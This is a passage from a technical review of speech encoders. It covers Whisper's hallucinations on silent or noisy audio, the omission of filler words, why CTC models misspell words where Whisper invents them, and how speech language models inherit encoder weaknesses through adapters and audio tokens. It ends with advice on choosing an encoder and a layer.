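Other studies report much higher rates for the same model. Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (*Calm-Whisper*, 2025) found that it produced output for 99.97% of 8,732 clips of city noise. They counted any output, whereas Barański and colleagues ignored outputs with only punctuation or symbols. Barański and colleagues also used OpenAI's own software, whose built-in checks may have suppressed some text. In Wang and colleagues' test, the model produced only the word "so" for more than half of the clips, and 8.5% of the outputs were longer than five tokens. The near-100%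 figure therefore mostly reflects stray words rather than invented sentences.

### Where in the model it happens, and what helps

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the hallucinations in the decoder's attention heads, the parallel parts of a layer that each combine information differently. Large-v3 has 20 self-attention heads in each of its 32 decoder layers. Disabling three of them in every layer lowered the hallucination rate from 99.97% to 24.10%, but raised the WER on LibriSpeech clean from 2.12% to 3.57%. Wang and colleagues attribute over 75% of the hallucinations to these three heads. This attribution is too simple because the heads interact. Disabling two of the three together left more hallucinations than disabling one of those two alone.

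Repetition seems to arise elsewhere, in the cross-attention through which the decoder reads the encoder's vectors. Glazer and colleagues replaced or removed the output of different parts of the decoder while Whisper was repeating itself. Only changes to cross-attention had an effect, and changing a single head out of 640 had a disproportionately large one.

The encoder is also involved in hallucination. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a linear classifier can extract information related to hallucination from the encoder's vectors, and that deeper layers contain more of it. They then cut large-v3's hallucination rate on audio without speech from 86.88% to 27.33% by changing these vectors during transcription, using features found by a sparse autoencoder.

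Training the model to output nothing when there is no speech can make it worse at transcribing real speech. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the whole decoder on 105 hours of noise paired with empty transcripts, which almost eliminated hallucinations but made the model useless on speech. Fine-tuning only the three heads in each layer worked much better. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) describes a milder form of the same problem. A Malay version of Whisper, whose training included audio without speech, wrote words for only 16.7% of silent clips, compared with 61.9% for large-v3. But when someone spoke one of Whisper's typical hallucinated phrases, the Malay version recovered it only 41.1% of the time, compared with 69.8% for large-v3.

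Zolkepli therefore fine-tuned large-v3 both on audio without speech and on synthetic recordings of those phrases, so that "thank you for watching" was sometimes the correct transcript. Adding the spoken phrases reduced invented words on real recordings without speech in 31 of 33 paired experiments, and improved recovery of the phrases in 32. The table shows the results for the best model alongside the other methods. The "before" rates differ because the studies used different recordings and ways of counting.

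| Method | Recordings without speech that produced text, before and after (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning the whole decoder on noise (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97 → 0.01 | LibriSpeech WER rises to 100% |
| Fine-tuning three heads per layer on noise (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97 → 15.51 | LibriSpeech WER 2.12% → 2.19% |
| Changing the encoder's vectors (Aparin and colleagues) | 86.88 → 27.33 | small rise in WER |
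| Fine-tuning on non-speech audio and spoken phrases (Zolkepli) | 99.9 → 47.8 | LibriSpeech WER 3.5% → 4.1%; average character error rate in 58 languages 30.5% → 39.8% |

Software around the model can also reduce invented text. Barański and colleagues took 80 recordings that Whisper transcribed correctly and added noise before or after the speech, which raised the WER to 104.8%. When a separate speech detector cut out the noise first, the WER was 8.0%. Deleting repetitions and known hallucinated phrases from the output instead gave 17.1%, and combining the two methods gave 6.5%. The list of phrases to delete has to leave out "thank you", because people often say it.

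### Fillers, repetitions and false starts

Subtitle writers also usually drop things that people did say, such as "um", repeated words and abandoned starts, and a model trained on their captions learns to do the same. *Automatic Disfluency Detection from Untranscribed Speech* (2023) measured the effect by scoring fluent and disfluent words separately. Whisper's WER was 5% on fluent words and 71% on disfluent ones. After fine-tuning on verbatim transcripts of phone calls, these rates fell to 3% and 16%.

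Newer recognisers also leave out fillers. *UMAI* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR wrote 713 fillers on a verbatim transcription test that contains 3,072, and that 704 of the 713 were correct. The model evidently can recognise "um" and "uh" but omits most of them.

Whether tidying speech counts as an error depends on the transcript's purpose. Mei and colleagues showed six people with aphasia several versions of a halting sentence, and all six preferred the most heavily tidied one as closest to what the speaker meant. But a clinician diagnosing aphasia or tracking recovery may need the repetitions and broken-off words, and a linguist studying hesitation needs them as data. *WhisperD* (2025) describes related problems with the speech of people with dementia. Whisper often produced words based on the preceding sentence, and it output nothing when a person spoke quietly.

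Ordinary tests can miss these errors because evaluators often delete fillers from both the reference transcript and the model's output before counting errors. This choice can change which system ranks higher. Mei and colleagues found that, on the speech of people with aphasia, Whisper made fewer errors than Amazon's service when they kept disfluencies in the texts, but more when they removed them.

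Whisper has no setting for verbatim output. Users can prompt it with example text that contains fillers, but *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) warns that this often makes Whisper add words that are not in the audio. Fine-tuning is more reliable. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), a version of Whisper large-v2 fine-tuned for verbatim transcription, had a WER within one percentage point of the original's on LibriSpeech and Common Voice. The transcription company Rev's own model, described in *Reverb* (2024), has a setting that ranges from tidied to verbatim output. Rev reports that caption readers prefer the midpoint.

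### Why CTC models misspell instead

Without a language model, a wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned with CTC tends to misspell words, as in "lunden" for "London", rather than invent them. The reason lies in how CTC calculates probabilities. With $\pi_t$ as the letter or blank at frame $t$, the probability of a frame-by-frame sequence is

$$p(\pi \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(\pi_t \mid x)$$

In a CTC model, each frame's output probabilities depend on the audio but not on the letters chosen for other frames, so having output "thanks for" does not make "watching" more likely. The model also learns to assign blanks to pauses in ordinary speech, so it can assign blanks throughout a silent recording and output no text. These properties don't fully prevent invented text, because the encoder processes the whole recording and can learn which words tend to occur together.

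This should prevent invented sentences, but it may not prevent tidying. If the fine-tuning transcripts leave out "um", a CTC model can learn to output blanks for the frames where "um" is spoken.

Evidence from audio without speech supports the explanation. In Wang and colleagues' test on city noise, Whisper produced text for 99.97% of the clips and NVIDIA's Conformer-CTC for 13.52%. Conformer-CTC learned from transcripts too, so training on text does not by itself cause a high rate of hallucination. But the two models' training data also differ, and the captions Whisper was trained on may contain much more unsupported text.

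Results on real speech are less clear. In *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025) compared Whisper with two models fine-tuned for English transcription, a HuBERT model and a multilingual wav2vec 2.0 model. They used GPT-4o mini to check each transcript against the reference for hallucinations. Each cell below gives the WER, followed by the share of recordings with a hallucination.

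| Test recordings | wav2vec 2.0 | HuBERT Large | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | 6.5 / 0.0 | 2.2 / 0.1 | 2.2 / 0.3 |
| Interviews with celebrities | 43.4 / 6.2 | 21.3 / 2.4 | 15.5 / 7.9 |
| Air traffic control | 63.0 / 19.6 | 50.0 / 11.0 | 65.3 / 17.6 |
| Speech in the home | 64.0 / 18.6 | 58.5 / 14.3 | 32.4 / 15.8 |
| Medical consultations | 47.9 / 13.7 | 32.2 / 12.0 | 19.2 / 4.5 |
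| Meetings | 53.0 / 22.7 | 44.4 / 29.5 | 23.4 / 10.1 |

Atwany and colleagues conclude that the CTC models hallucinate less relative to their total errors. That fits the results for celebrity interviews, where HuBERT made more errors than Whisper but fewer than a third as many hallucinations. In meetings, however, HuBERT's hallucination rate was almost three times Whisper's, and it was higher even relative to WER. Some of this may be due to the judge, GPT-4o mini, which received only the reference and the transcript as text. A badly misspelled sentence can look unrelated to the reference even if it would sound similar when read aloud. The judge agreed with a human annotator 60% of the time, while two human annotators agreed 71% of the time.

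### What remains if only the encoder is used

A classifier trained on Whisper's encoder doesn't use the decoder, the part that writes text, so it can't produce invented sentences or names. It can probably also learn to recognise audio likely to cause hallucinations, since Aparin and colleagues found that a linear classifier can do this using the encoder's vectors.

Adding a new text decoder to Whisper's encoder can bring hallucination back. Qwen2-Audio's encoder was initialized from Whisper's, and a language model produces its text. In Atwany and colleagues' test, it hallucinated on 32.1% of the celebrity interviews, four times as often as Whisper large-v3. Training data for a new decoder on this encoder should therefore include recordings whose correct output is empty.

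It is less certain whether the encoder itself represents fillers weakly. Verbatim fine-tuning restores them to the output, which might mean that the encoder had already represented them, but fine-tuning can also change the encoder. Probing a frozen encoder for "um" and "uh" before fine-tuning would settle the question. The speaker names in the transcripts could even have improved the encoder, because learning to predict a name can train it to represent the voice. This is speculation, and testing it would require training the model with and without the names.

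### Errors passed on through machine-made labels

Frieske and Shi's experiment shows that a model can copy wrong transcripts if they recur often enough. Large-v2 transcribed most of the audio used to train large-v3, but the experiment does not show that large-v3 copied large-v2's mistakes.

Zolkepli found that large-v2 wrote words for 85.7% of 42 clips of silence, and large-v3 for 61.9%. On 1,168 other sounds without speech, the figures were 98.8% and 89.9%. The fault was less common in large-v3, so training on large-v2's output did not make it worse overall. Large-v3 may have inherited the fault from those machine-made labels, but it could also have learned the same phrases from the weakly labelled part of its training data.

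Distil-Whisper is a more direct test because its developers trained smaller models on Whisper's transcripts, after discarding those with a WER above a set limit. Atwany and colleagues found that the version trained on large-v2's output hallucinated less often than large-v2 on meetings (11.2% against 15.8%) and celebrity interviews (7.2% against 11.2%), but more often on air traffic control (29.6% against 19.6%).

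Zolkepli argues that such filters remove Whisper's invented transcripts from the training data but don't stop the new model from hallucinating. When developers delete these transcripts, they usually delete the silent or noisy recordings as well, so the model never learns to output nothing for them. Speech collections contain few such recordings to begin with. One search found that Whisper failed on 54.70% of clips from AudioSet, where the audio is uncut, but on only 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, where the clips are cut to contain speech. Zolkepli's argument is plausible, but the five models in the benchmark don't include Distil-Whisper or the NVIDIA models that Zolkepli expects to inherit the fault.

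Transcripts with missing fillers are probably harder to filter out than transcripts with invented sentences. A program that compares a machine transcript with a human caption can detect an extra sentence, but not an "um" that both leave out. Qwen3-ASR's missing fillers could have come from machine-made labels or directly from tidied human captions, and the test results don't show which.

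## What speech language models and audio tokens take over from these encoders

A speech language model is a large language model that accepts speech and sometimes also produces it. Many of these models contain one of the encoders described here, or a component that learned from one. Developers can connect speech to the language model in two ways. They can pass the encoder's vectors through an adapter, a small network that converts them into vectors like those the language model uses for words. Or they can convert speech into audio tokens, which are labels from a fixed list, and have the language model treat these as additional words.

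### Encoder vectors passed through an adapter

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for LLM with Strong ASR Capacity*, compared speech encoders by connecting each one to the same language model through a very small adapter. For a ten-second clip, WavLM Large produces about 500 vectors of 1,024 numbers. The software joins every five neighbouring vectors end to end, which leaves 100 vectors of 5,120 numbers. The adapter's first layer shortens each vector to 2,048 numbers and sets the negative ones to zero. Its second layer expands each to 4,096 numbers, the length of a word vector in Vicuna, a chat model with about 7 billion parameters. Vicuna receives these 100 vectors with an instruction to transcribe, and writes the text.

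Training raises the probability of the correct transcript, but the encoder and Vicuna stay frozen. Only the adapter changes, and it has

$$5{,}120 \times 2{,}048 + 2{,}048 \times 4{,}096 \approx 18.9 \text{ million}$$

weights. Ma and colleagues trained it on the 960 hours of LibriSpeech. For their best system, which they call SLAM-ASR, this took four hours on four graphics processors. The table shows the WER on LibriSpeech with different encoders.

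| Encoder | Parameters | WER, clean (%) | WER, other (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (spectrogram only) | | 68.95 | 99.37 |
| HuBERT Base | 95M | 5.39 | 11.99 |
| WavLM Base | 94M | 4.14 | 9.66 |
| Whisper Small | 87M | 4.19 | 9.50 |
| HuBERT Large | 317M | 4.53 | 8.74 |
| WavLM Large | 315M | 2.37 | 4.90 |
| Whisper Medium | 306M | 2.72 | 6.79 |
| Whisper large-v2 | 635M | 2.58 | 6.47 |
| HuBERT Large, fine-tuned on LibriSpeech | 317M | 2.30 | 4.53 |
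| HuBERT X-Large, fine-tuned on LibriSpeech (SLAM-ASR) | 964M | 1.94 | 3.81 |

When paired with a text model, WavLM Large did better than a Whisper encoder twice its size, even though Whisper was trained on transcripts. The performance gap between HuBERT Large and WavLM Large, which share an objective, was also bigger than the gap between WavLM Large and either large Whisper encoder.

However, every recording in this experiment comes from audiobooks. HuBERT and WavLM had audiobooks in their pretraining data, and the two best encoders were also trained on the same LibriSpeech transcripts as the adapter. Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 can tie on LibriSpeech but differ by a factor of two on other speech, so this ranking could easily reverse on meetings or phone calls. Ma and colleagues report no tests on either.

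Replacing Whisper large-v2's decoder with Vicuna, a bigger language model, did little to improve speech recognition accuracy. With its own decoder, large-v2 has a word error rate (WER) of 2.7% on the clean test set and 5.2% on the harder one. With Vicuna, the WER was slightly lower on the clean set and higher on the harder one.

Ma and colleagues also tried training the encoder along with the adapter, using large-v2 and a smaller language model, TinyLLaMA-Chat. The WER rose from 4.33% to 12.79% on the clean set and from 8.62% to 22.83% on the other set. They conclude that about 1,000 hours of speech is too little to train an encoder through a language model. Alibaba did train the encoder of its audio language model, Qwen-Audio, this way, but with more than 30,000 hours of transcribed speech. When Ma and colleagues connected that encoder to Vicuna, it worked slightly better than the original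 Whisper encoder, so what it had learned was not specific to one language model.

### From borrowed encoders to new ones

Whisper's encoder has been the usual choice for systems built to understand speech. Qwen-Audio's encoder started from Whisper large-v2, and its successors Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni kept encoders derived from Whisper. The encoders in Mistral's Voxtral and NVIDIA's Audio Flamingo 3, both from July 2025, started from large-v3. So did the encoder in xVox-Audio-Captioner, a 2026 model from Salesforce that describes speech, music and other sounds.

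Some developers combine two encoders because they do not expect one to supply everything the language model needs. SALMONN adds BEATs, an encoder for general sounds, to Whisper, and WavLLM adds WavLM to represent the speaker's voice. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the language model can use only what the encoder passes on, and that each encoder favours either the content or the sound. The paper objects that using two encoders makes a system more complicated and requires more expertise in speech processing.

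Alibaba has since replaced Whisper's weights but still trains its encoder as Whisper's was trained, together with a decoder that predicts text. The *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes training the new encoder from scratch on 20 million hours of audio, about 30 times as much as the original Whisper had. Chinese and English speech with machine-made transcripts makes up 80% of the data, speech in other languages 10%, and tasks that involve understanding other aspects of audio 10%. The encoder outputs 12.5 vectors per second, compared with Whisper's 50, so the language model has less to process. During training, the span of audio that each frame could draw on varied between one and eight seconds, which prepares the encoder for live conversation.

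Transcripts produced by one generation of models are used to train the next. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech recogniser built on Qwen3-Omni, with an encoder pretrained on about 40 million hours of machine-labelled speech. According to the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), that recogniser then transcribed the 40 million hours used to train the next encoder. This encoder outputs only 6.25 vectors per second, and 30% of its training data is in languages other than Chinese and English, a larger share than for the previous encoder. The recogniser's tendency to omit "um" could therefore pass to an encoder that was not trained on Whisper's captions.

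Google went further with Gemma 4 12B in June 2026 and removed the audio encoder. Fan and colleagues tested this design by removing the encoder from Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. They fed a spectrogram through a few small layers into the language model and trained about 500 million added weights inside it on 64,000 hours of speech. The average WER on eight English test sets was 7.12%, compared with 6.97% with an encoder that started from random weights and 5.61% with one that started from its pretrained weights. A large enough language model can evidently learn to do much of what an encoder does, but using a pretrained encoder still reduced errors by about a fifth.

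### Speech as a sequence of tokens

A language model that speaks has to predict sound as well as receive it. Predicting sound is easier if the model can choose the next item from a list, as it does with text. *Recent Advances in Discrete Speech Tokens* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) reviews the main ways to make such a list.

The oldest approach groups the vectors from one HuBERT layer with k-means and uses the clusters as labels, as in HuBERT's own training, so one second of speech becomes 50 labels. Many systems merge repeats to shorten the sequence, so 17, 17, 17, 402, 402, 9 becomes 17, 402, 9, but this loses how long each sound lasted. Giving each frequent sequence, such as "17, 17, 17", its own label shortens the input without losing the durations. The language model learns to predict the next label, and a vocoder turns the labels back into sound.

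Mimi, a tokeniser made for the conversational model Moshi, learns primarily to reconstruct the sound. It belongs to a family that uses residual quantisation: one quantiser replaces a vector $x_1$ with the nearest entry $c_1$ in its codebook, the next quantiser receives what is left over, and so on:

$$x_{i+1} = x_i - c_i$$

Each step brings the sum of the chosen entries closer to the original vector. Mimi also has a separate quantiser trained to produce output close to WavLM's vectors for the same audio. This is distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, and Mimi runs without WavLM after training.

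The S³ tokeniser, from the speech synthesis system CosyVoice, uses a quantiser placed in the middle of a speech recogniser. The whole network is trained to produce the correct transcript, so the tokens the quantiser outputs have to carry enough information for the second half of the recogniser to predict the words.

These methods differ in how much room they leave for detail. With $Q$ quantisers, each choosing from $V_i$ entries $F_i$ times a second, the limit is

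$$\text{bits per second} = \sum_{i=1}^{Q} F_i \lceil \log_2 V_i \rceil$$

HuBERT labels from 2,048 clusters carry at most 550 bits per second, at 50 labels per second and 11 bits per label. Mimi's eight quantisers each produce 12.5 codes per second, also from 2,048 entries, which gives 1,100 bits per second.

Guo and colleagues turned the tokens back into speech and measured how well it preserved the original. Pitch error is the percentage of the pitch contour that was badly wrong. For the last two columns, they gave the vocoder a sample of a different speaker's voice and measured how closely the output resembled that speaker and how well its pitch followed the original. A score of 1 is a perfect match in both columns.

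| Tokens | Bits per second | WER (%) | Pitch error (%) | Similarity to new voice | Pitch match after voice change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original recording) | | 1.16 | 0 | | |
| EnCodec, trained only to reconstruct sound | 6,000 | 1.53 | 1.33 | | |
| Mimi | 1,100 | 2.44 | 1.68 | | |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, its own training codes | 900 | 3.24 | 2.92 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large, clusters from layer 14 | 550 | 2.51 | 9.57 | 0.88 | 0.49 |
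| HuBERT Large, clusters from layer 24 | 550 | 1.86 | 15.65 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| WavLM Large, clusters from layer 24 | 550 | 1.67 | 17.94 | 0.87 | 0.37 |
| S³ | 600 | 2.12 | 4.25 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

The clusters from HuBERT and WavLM preserve words better than Mimi does while using half as many bits, although the test recordings are audiobooks, which favours the clusters. However, the clusters lose much of the pitch. S³, which was trained with transcripts, has about a quarter of their pitch error, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for learning from audio alone.

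Guo and colleagues explain that HuBERT's continuous vectors contain prosody, but speech sounds dominate them, so clustering discards the rest. The S³ quantiser, by contrast, was trained together with a speech recogniser, and intonation helps recognition. How much prosody the tokens keep also depends on where in the model they come from. In the two wav2vec 2.0 rows, which use the same model, codes made before the Transformer layers have less than a third of the pitch error of clusters from layer 14. The HuBERT and WavLM clusters come from the last layer, and clusters from an earlier one might have kept more prosody.

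How much of the speaker's voice these tokens retain needs a separate test, because their vocoder, unlike Mimi, always takes the voice from a sample recording. When Guo and colleagues used the original recording as the sample, the output resembled the original speaker whatever the tokens contained. Using a sample from a different speaker is more informative, because the output would resemble the new speaker less if the tokens carried much of the old voice. By this measure, the clusters and S³ retain about equally little of the speaker, and wav2vec 2.0's training codes retain more.

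Tokens also lose information that matters for understanding speech. Guo and colleagues report that tokens do worse than continuous vectors on many speech-understanding tasks, and much worse on tasks about the speaker. They say this is why most language models that only need to understand speech take continuous input. Qwen3-Omni receives speech as continuous vectors from an encoder trained, like Whisper, to predict text, but generates speech as tokens. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026) uses Mimi to recreate the token labels for that speech output. If the original labels came from Mimi, Qwen3-Omni produces speech using a tokeniser partly shaped by WavLM.

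### Whether a weakness comes from the encoder

When a speech language model misses a sarcastic tone, the encoder may have lost the tone, or the language model may have failed to use it. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for where the tone is lost, using recordings of four people speaking the same sentences in seven styles, such as happy, sad and whispering. They trained linear probes on three speakers at a time and tested them on the fourth. They also asked each model to describe the tone in its own words. Guessing at random among the seven styles would be right 14% of the time.

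| | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen2.5-Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the best encoder layer (%) | 82 | 85 | 85 |
| Probe on the last decoder layer (%) | 79 | 74 | 60 |
| Style correctly named in the answer (%) | 20 | 54 | 23 |
| Whispering correctly named (%) | 1 | 94 | 15 |

Speaking style was easy to decode from every encoder, including the original Whisper large-v2 (83%). In Qwen2-Audio, it could still be decoded at the end of the language model, but the model's answers hardly reflected it. For the sentence "Go to hell!", Qwen2-Audio labeled the speaker angry or disgusted in six of the seven speaking styles.

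Koduru and colleagues measured how far the answers depend on the words. With $\hat{t}$ as the tone named, $x$ as the sentence and $e$ as the true style, they calculated

$$\frac{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat{t}, x)}{\mathrm{NMI}(\hat{t}, x) + \mathrm{NMI}(\hat{t}, e)}$$

Normalised mutual information (NMI) is 0 when two variables are independent and 1 when each completely determines the other. For Qwen2-Audio, the ratio is 0.2335/(0.2335 + 0.0056) ≈ 0.98, so the words account for nearly everything. For Qwen2.5-Omni, it is 0.27. Both values are too high because there are many more sentences than styles. Sorting the sentences into seven groups lowered the values to 0.79 and 0.02, but Qwen2-Audio's was still much higher.

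The two Qwen models have nearly identical encoders derived from Whisper, so Whisper alone cannot explain Qwen2-Audio's failure. Koduru and colleagues attribute Qwen2.5-Omni's success to its training to produce speech as well as text. This is plausible but not established, since the two models also differ in their adapters and probably in their training data. The test also accounts for part of the gap between the probes' results and the models' answers, because the probes learned from labelled examples of the seven styles, while the models had to choose their own words.

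Waheed and colleagues found a similar gap for environmental sounds. Classifiers recognised the sounds well from the layers of Qwen2-Audio's language model, but when the instruction-tuned version was asked directly, its F1 score on ten sound classes was only 7%, below what random answers would be expected to score.

Other experiments do point to the encoder. *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* tests a language model that receives a transcript and a vector for prosody. The model performed worse on emotion, gender, age and accent when the prosody vector came from the original Whisper large-v3 instead of WhisperPro, the version trained further to reconstruct audio. Nothing else in the design changed, so this is fairly direct evidence that a language model can inherit Whisper's weak representation of the voice.

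Fan and colleagues also trained their encoder-free model on other tasks and compared it with the original Phi-4. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Task | Phi-4 with its encoder | Without an encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion (IEMOCAP) | 40.7 | 66.2 |
| Questions about speakers | 76.6 | 88.0 |
| Environmental sounds (ESC-50) | 36.0 | 67.9 |
| Spoken exam questions | 53.1 | 41.3 |
| The same kind of questions as text | 61.0 | 58.7 |

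They infer that the encoder had lost information about the voice and other sounds in compression, while making the words easier for the language model to reason about. But their additional training deliberately covered the kinds of task in the test, and they did not give a version with an encoder the same training. Phi-4's encoder is also not one of the four models. *Teaching LLMs to Hear Who Spoke What* (2026) makes a better-controlled comparison by training both designs on the same data. The model without an encoder was better on emotion and speaker verification, equal on gender and slightly worse on age.

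Training on transcripts does not seem to cause the problem in either study. Fan and colleagues' model scored 72.4% on emotion recognition when it had first learned to transcribe, up from 66.2% without that training. In the other study, such training helped with all four tasks. Part of the gain in emotion recognition may come from the words, which can reveal a speaker's emotion.

Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whisper-AuT*, attribute xVox-Audio-Captioner's need for a large amount of music and other non-speech data to Whisper's training data. They trained large-v3 further on a mix of 80% speech, 10% environmental sound and 10% music, using written descriptions as the targets for the environmental sound and music. Linear-probe accuracy rose from 54.5% to 77.5% on ESC-50 and from 81% to 86% on music genres, with no loss in recognising spoken keywords. Training an encoder to predict text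 can therefore teach it about sounds if the text describes them.

The starting point of 54.5% is surprisingly low, because the Whisper-AT study reached 87.0% on ESC-50 with the last layer of an earlier Whisper Large. Silence could explain much of the difference if Qiu and colleagues averaged over Whisper's full 30-second window, since these clips last only five seconds. They have not yet put the new encoder into xVox, so its effect on a language model is still a prediction.

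The evidence is weakest for accent. *Activation Steering for Accent Adaptation in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) compares an encoder's vectors for the same sentence in standard and accented English, layer by layer, to find where they diverge. This can locate a difference, but showing that the difference causes a language model's errors requires swapping the encoder. The WhisperPro comparison swaps encoders, but it measures how well the system identifies accents, not how well it understands accented speech.

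None of these studies connects Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM to the same language model and then tests for emotion, accent or background sound. Ma and colleagues swapped the encoders but measured only transcription. Repeating their procedure with an emotion test such as RAVDESS, in which speakers say the same words in every emotion, would take little work and would answer much of the question.

### Choosing an encoder and a layer

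A company that wants transcripts of English customer calls should first try a complete recogniser, either Whisper or a newer model, because this needs no training. If it wants to connect an encoder to a language model instead, Whisper's encoder is a safer starting point than WavLM, which does better on LibriSpeech but was trained on less varied recordings. The encoder's last layer is the natural one to use, because Whisper's decoder uses its output. If the company has less than about 1,000 hours of transcribed calls, it should freeze the encoder and train only the adapter. This training should include some recordings of silence and hold music with empty transcripts, to make the model less likely to invent text.

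A company that prefers a self-supervised encoder should fine-tune it on transcripts before connecting it to a language model, since this halved HuBERT Large's word error rate on clean speech in Ma and colleagues' test. Without fine-tuning, it is better to use a layer before the last few, because He and colleagues found a drop in the last layers.

For a study of speakers or emotion, WavLM Large with a weighted sum of its layers is a good default. It did best at recognising speakers with few labels, and the weighted sum avoids having to guess which layers hold the relevant information. Whisper is also worth testing if the recordings are noisy. Its last layer is not the best choice here, though the loss in accuracy can be small. Koduru and colleagues' probe for speaking style was 83.5% accurate at layer 24 of large-v2 and 81.6% at the last layer. Clustered tokens are a poor input because they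 lose pitch and voice. The training and test sets should have different speakers, and a study of emotion should include the same sentences spoken in several moods. Otherwise a high score may come from familiar voices or from the words.

A developer with five hours of transcribed speech and a few hundred hours of radio in a language can first check the published figures for Whisper's training data, because Whisper's accuracy in each language depends on how many transcribed hours it was trained on. If the language has few hours or none, a multilingual model in the wav2vec 2.0 line, such as XLS-R or MMS, is the better candidate. The developer can continue its self-supervised training on the radio recordings, then fine-tune the whole encoder with CTC on four of the five transcribed hours and add a language model built from whatever text exists. If there is too little computing power for fine-tuning,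 a weighted sum of the frozen layers is safer than the last layer alone. The developer can then use the fifth hour, from speakers who aren't in the other four, to test whether the result beats a fine-tuned Whisper.
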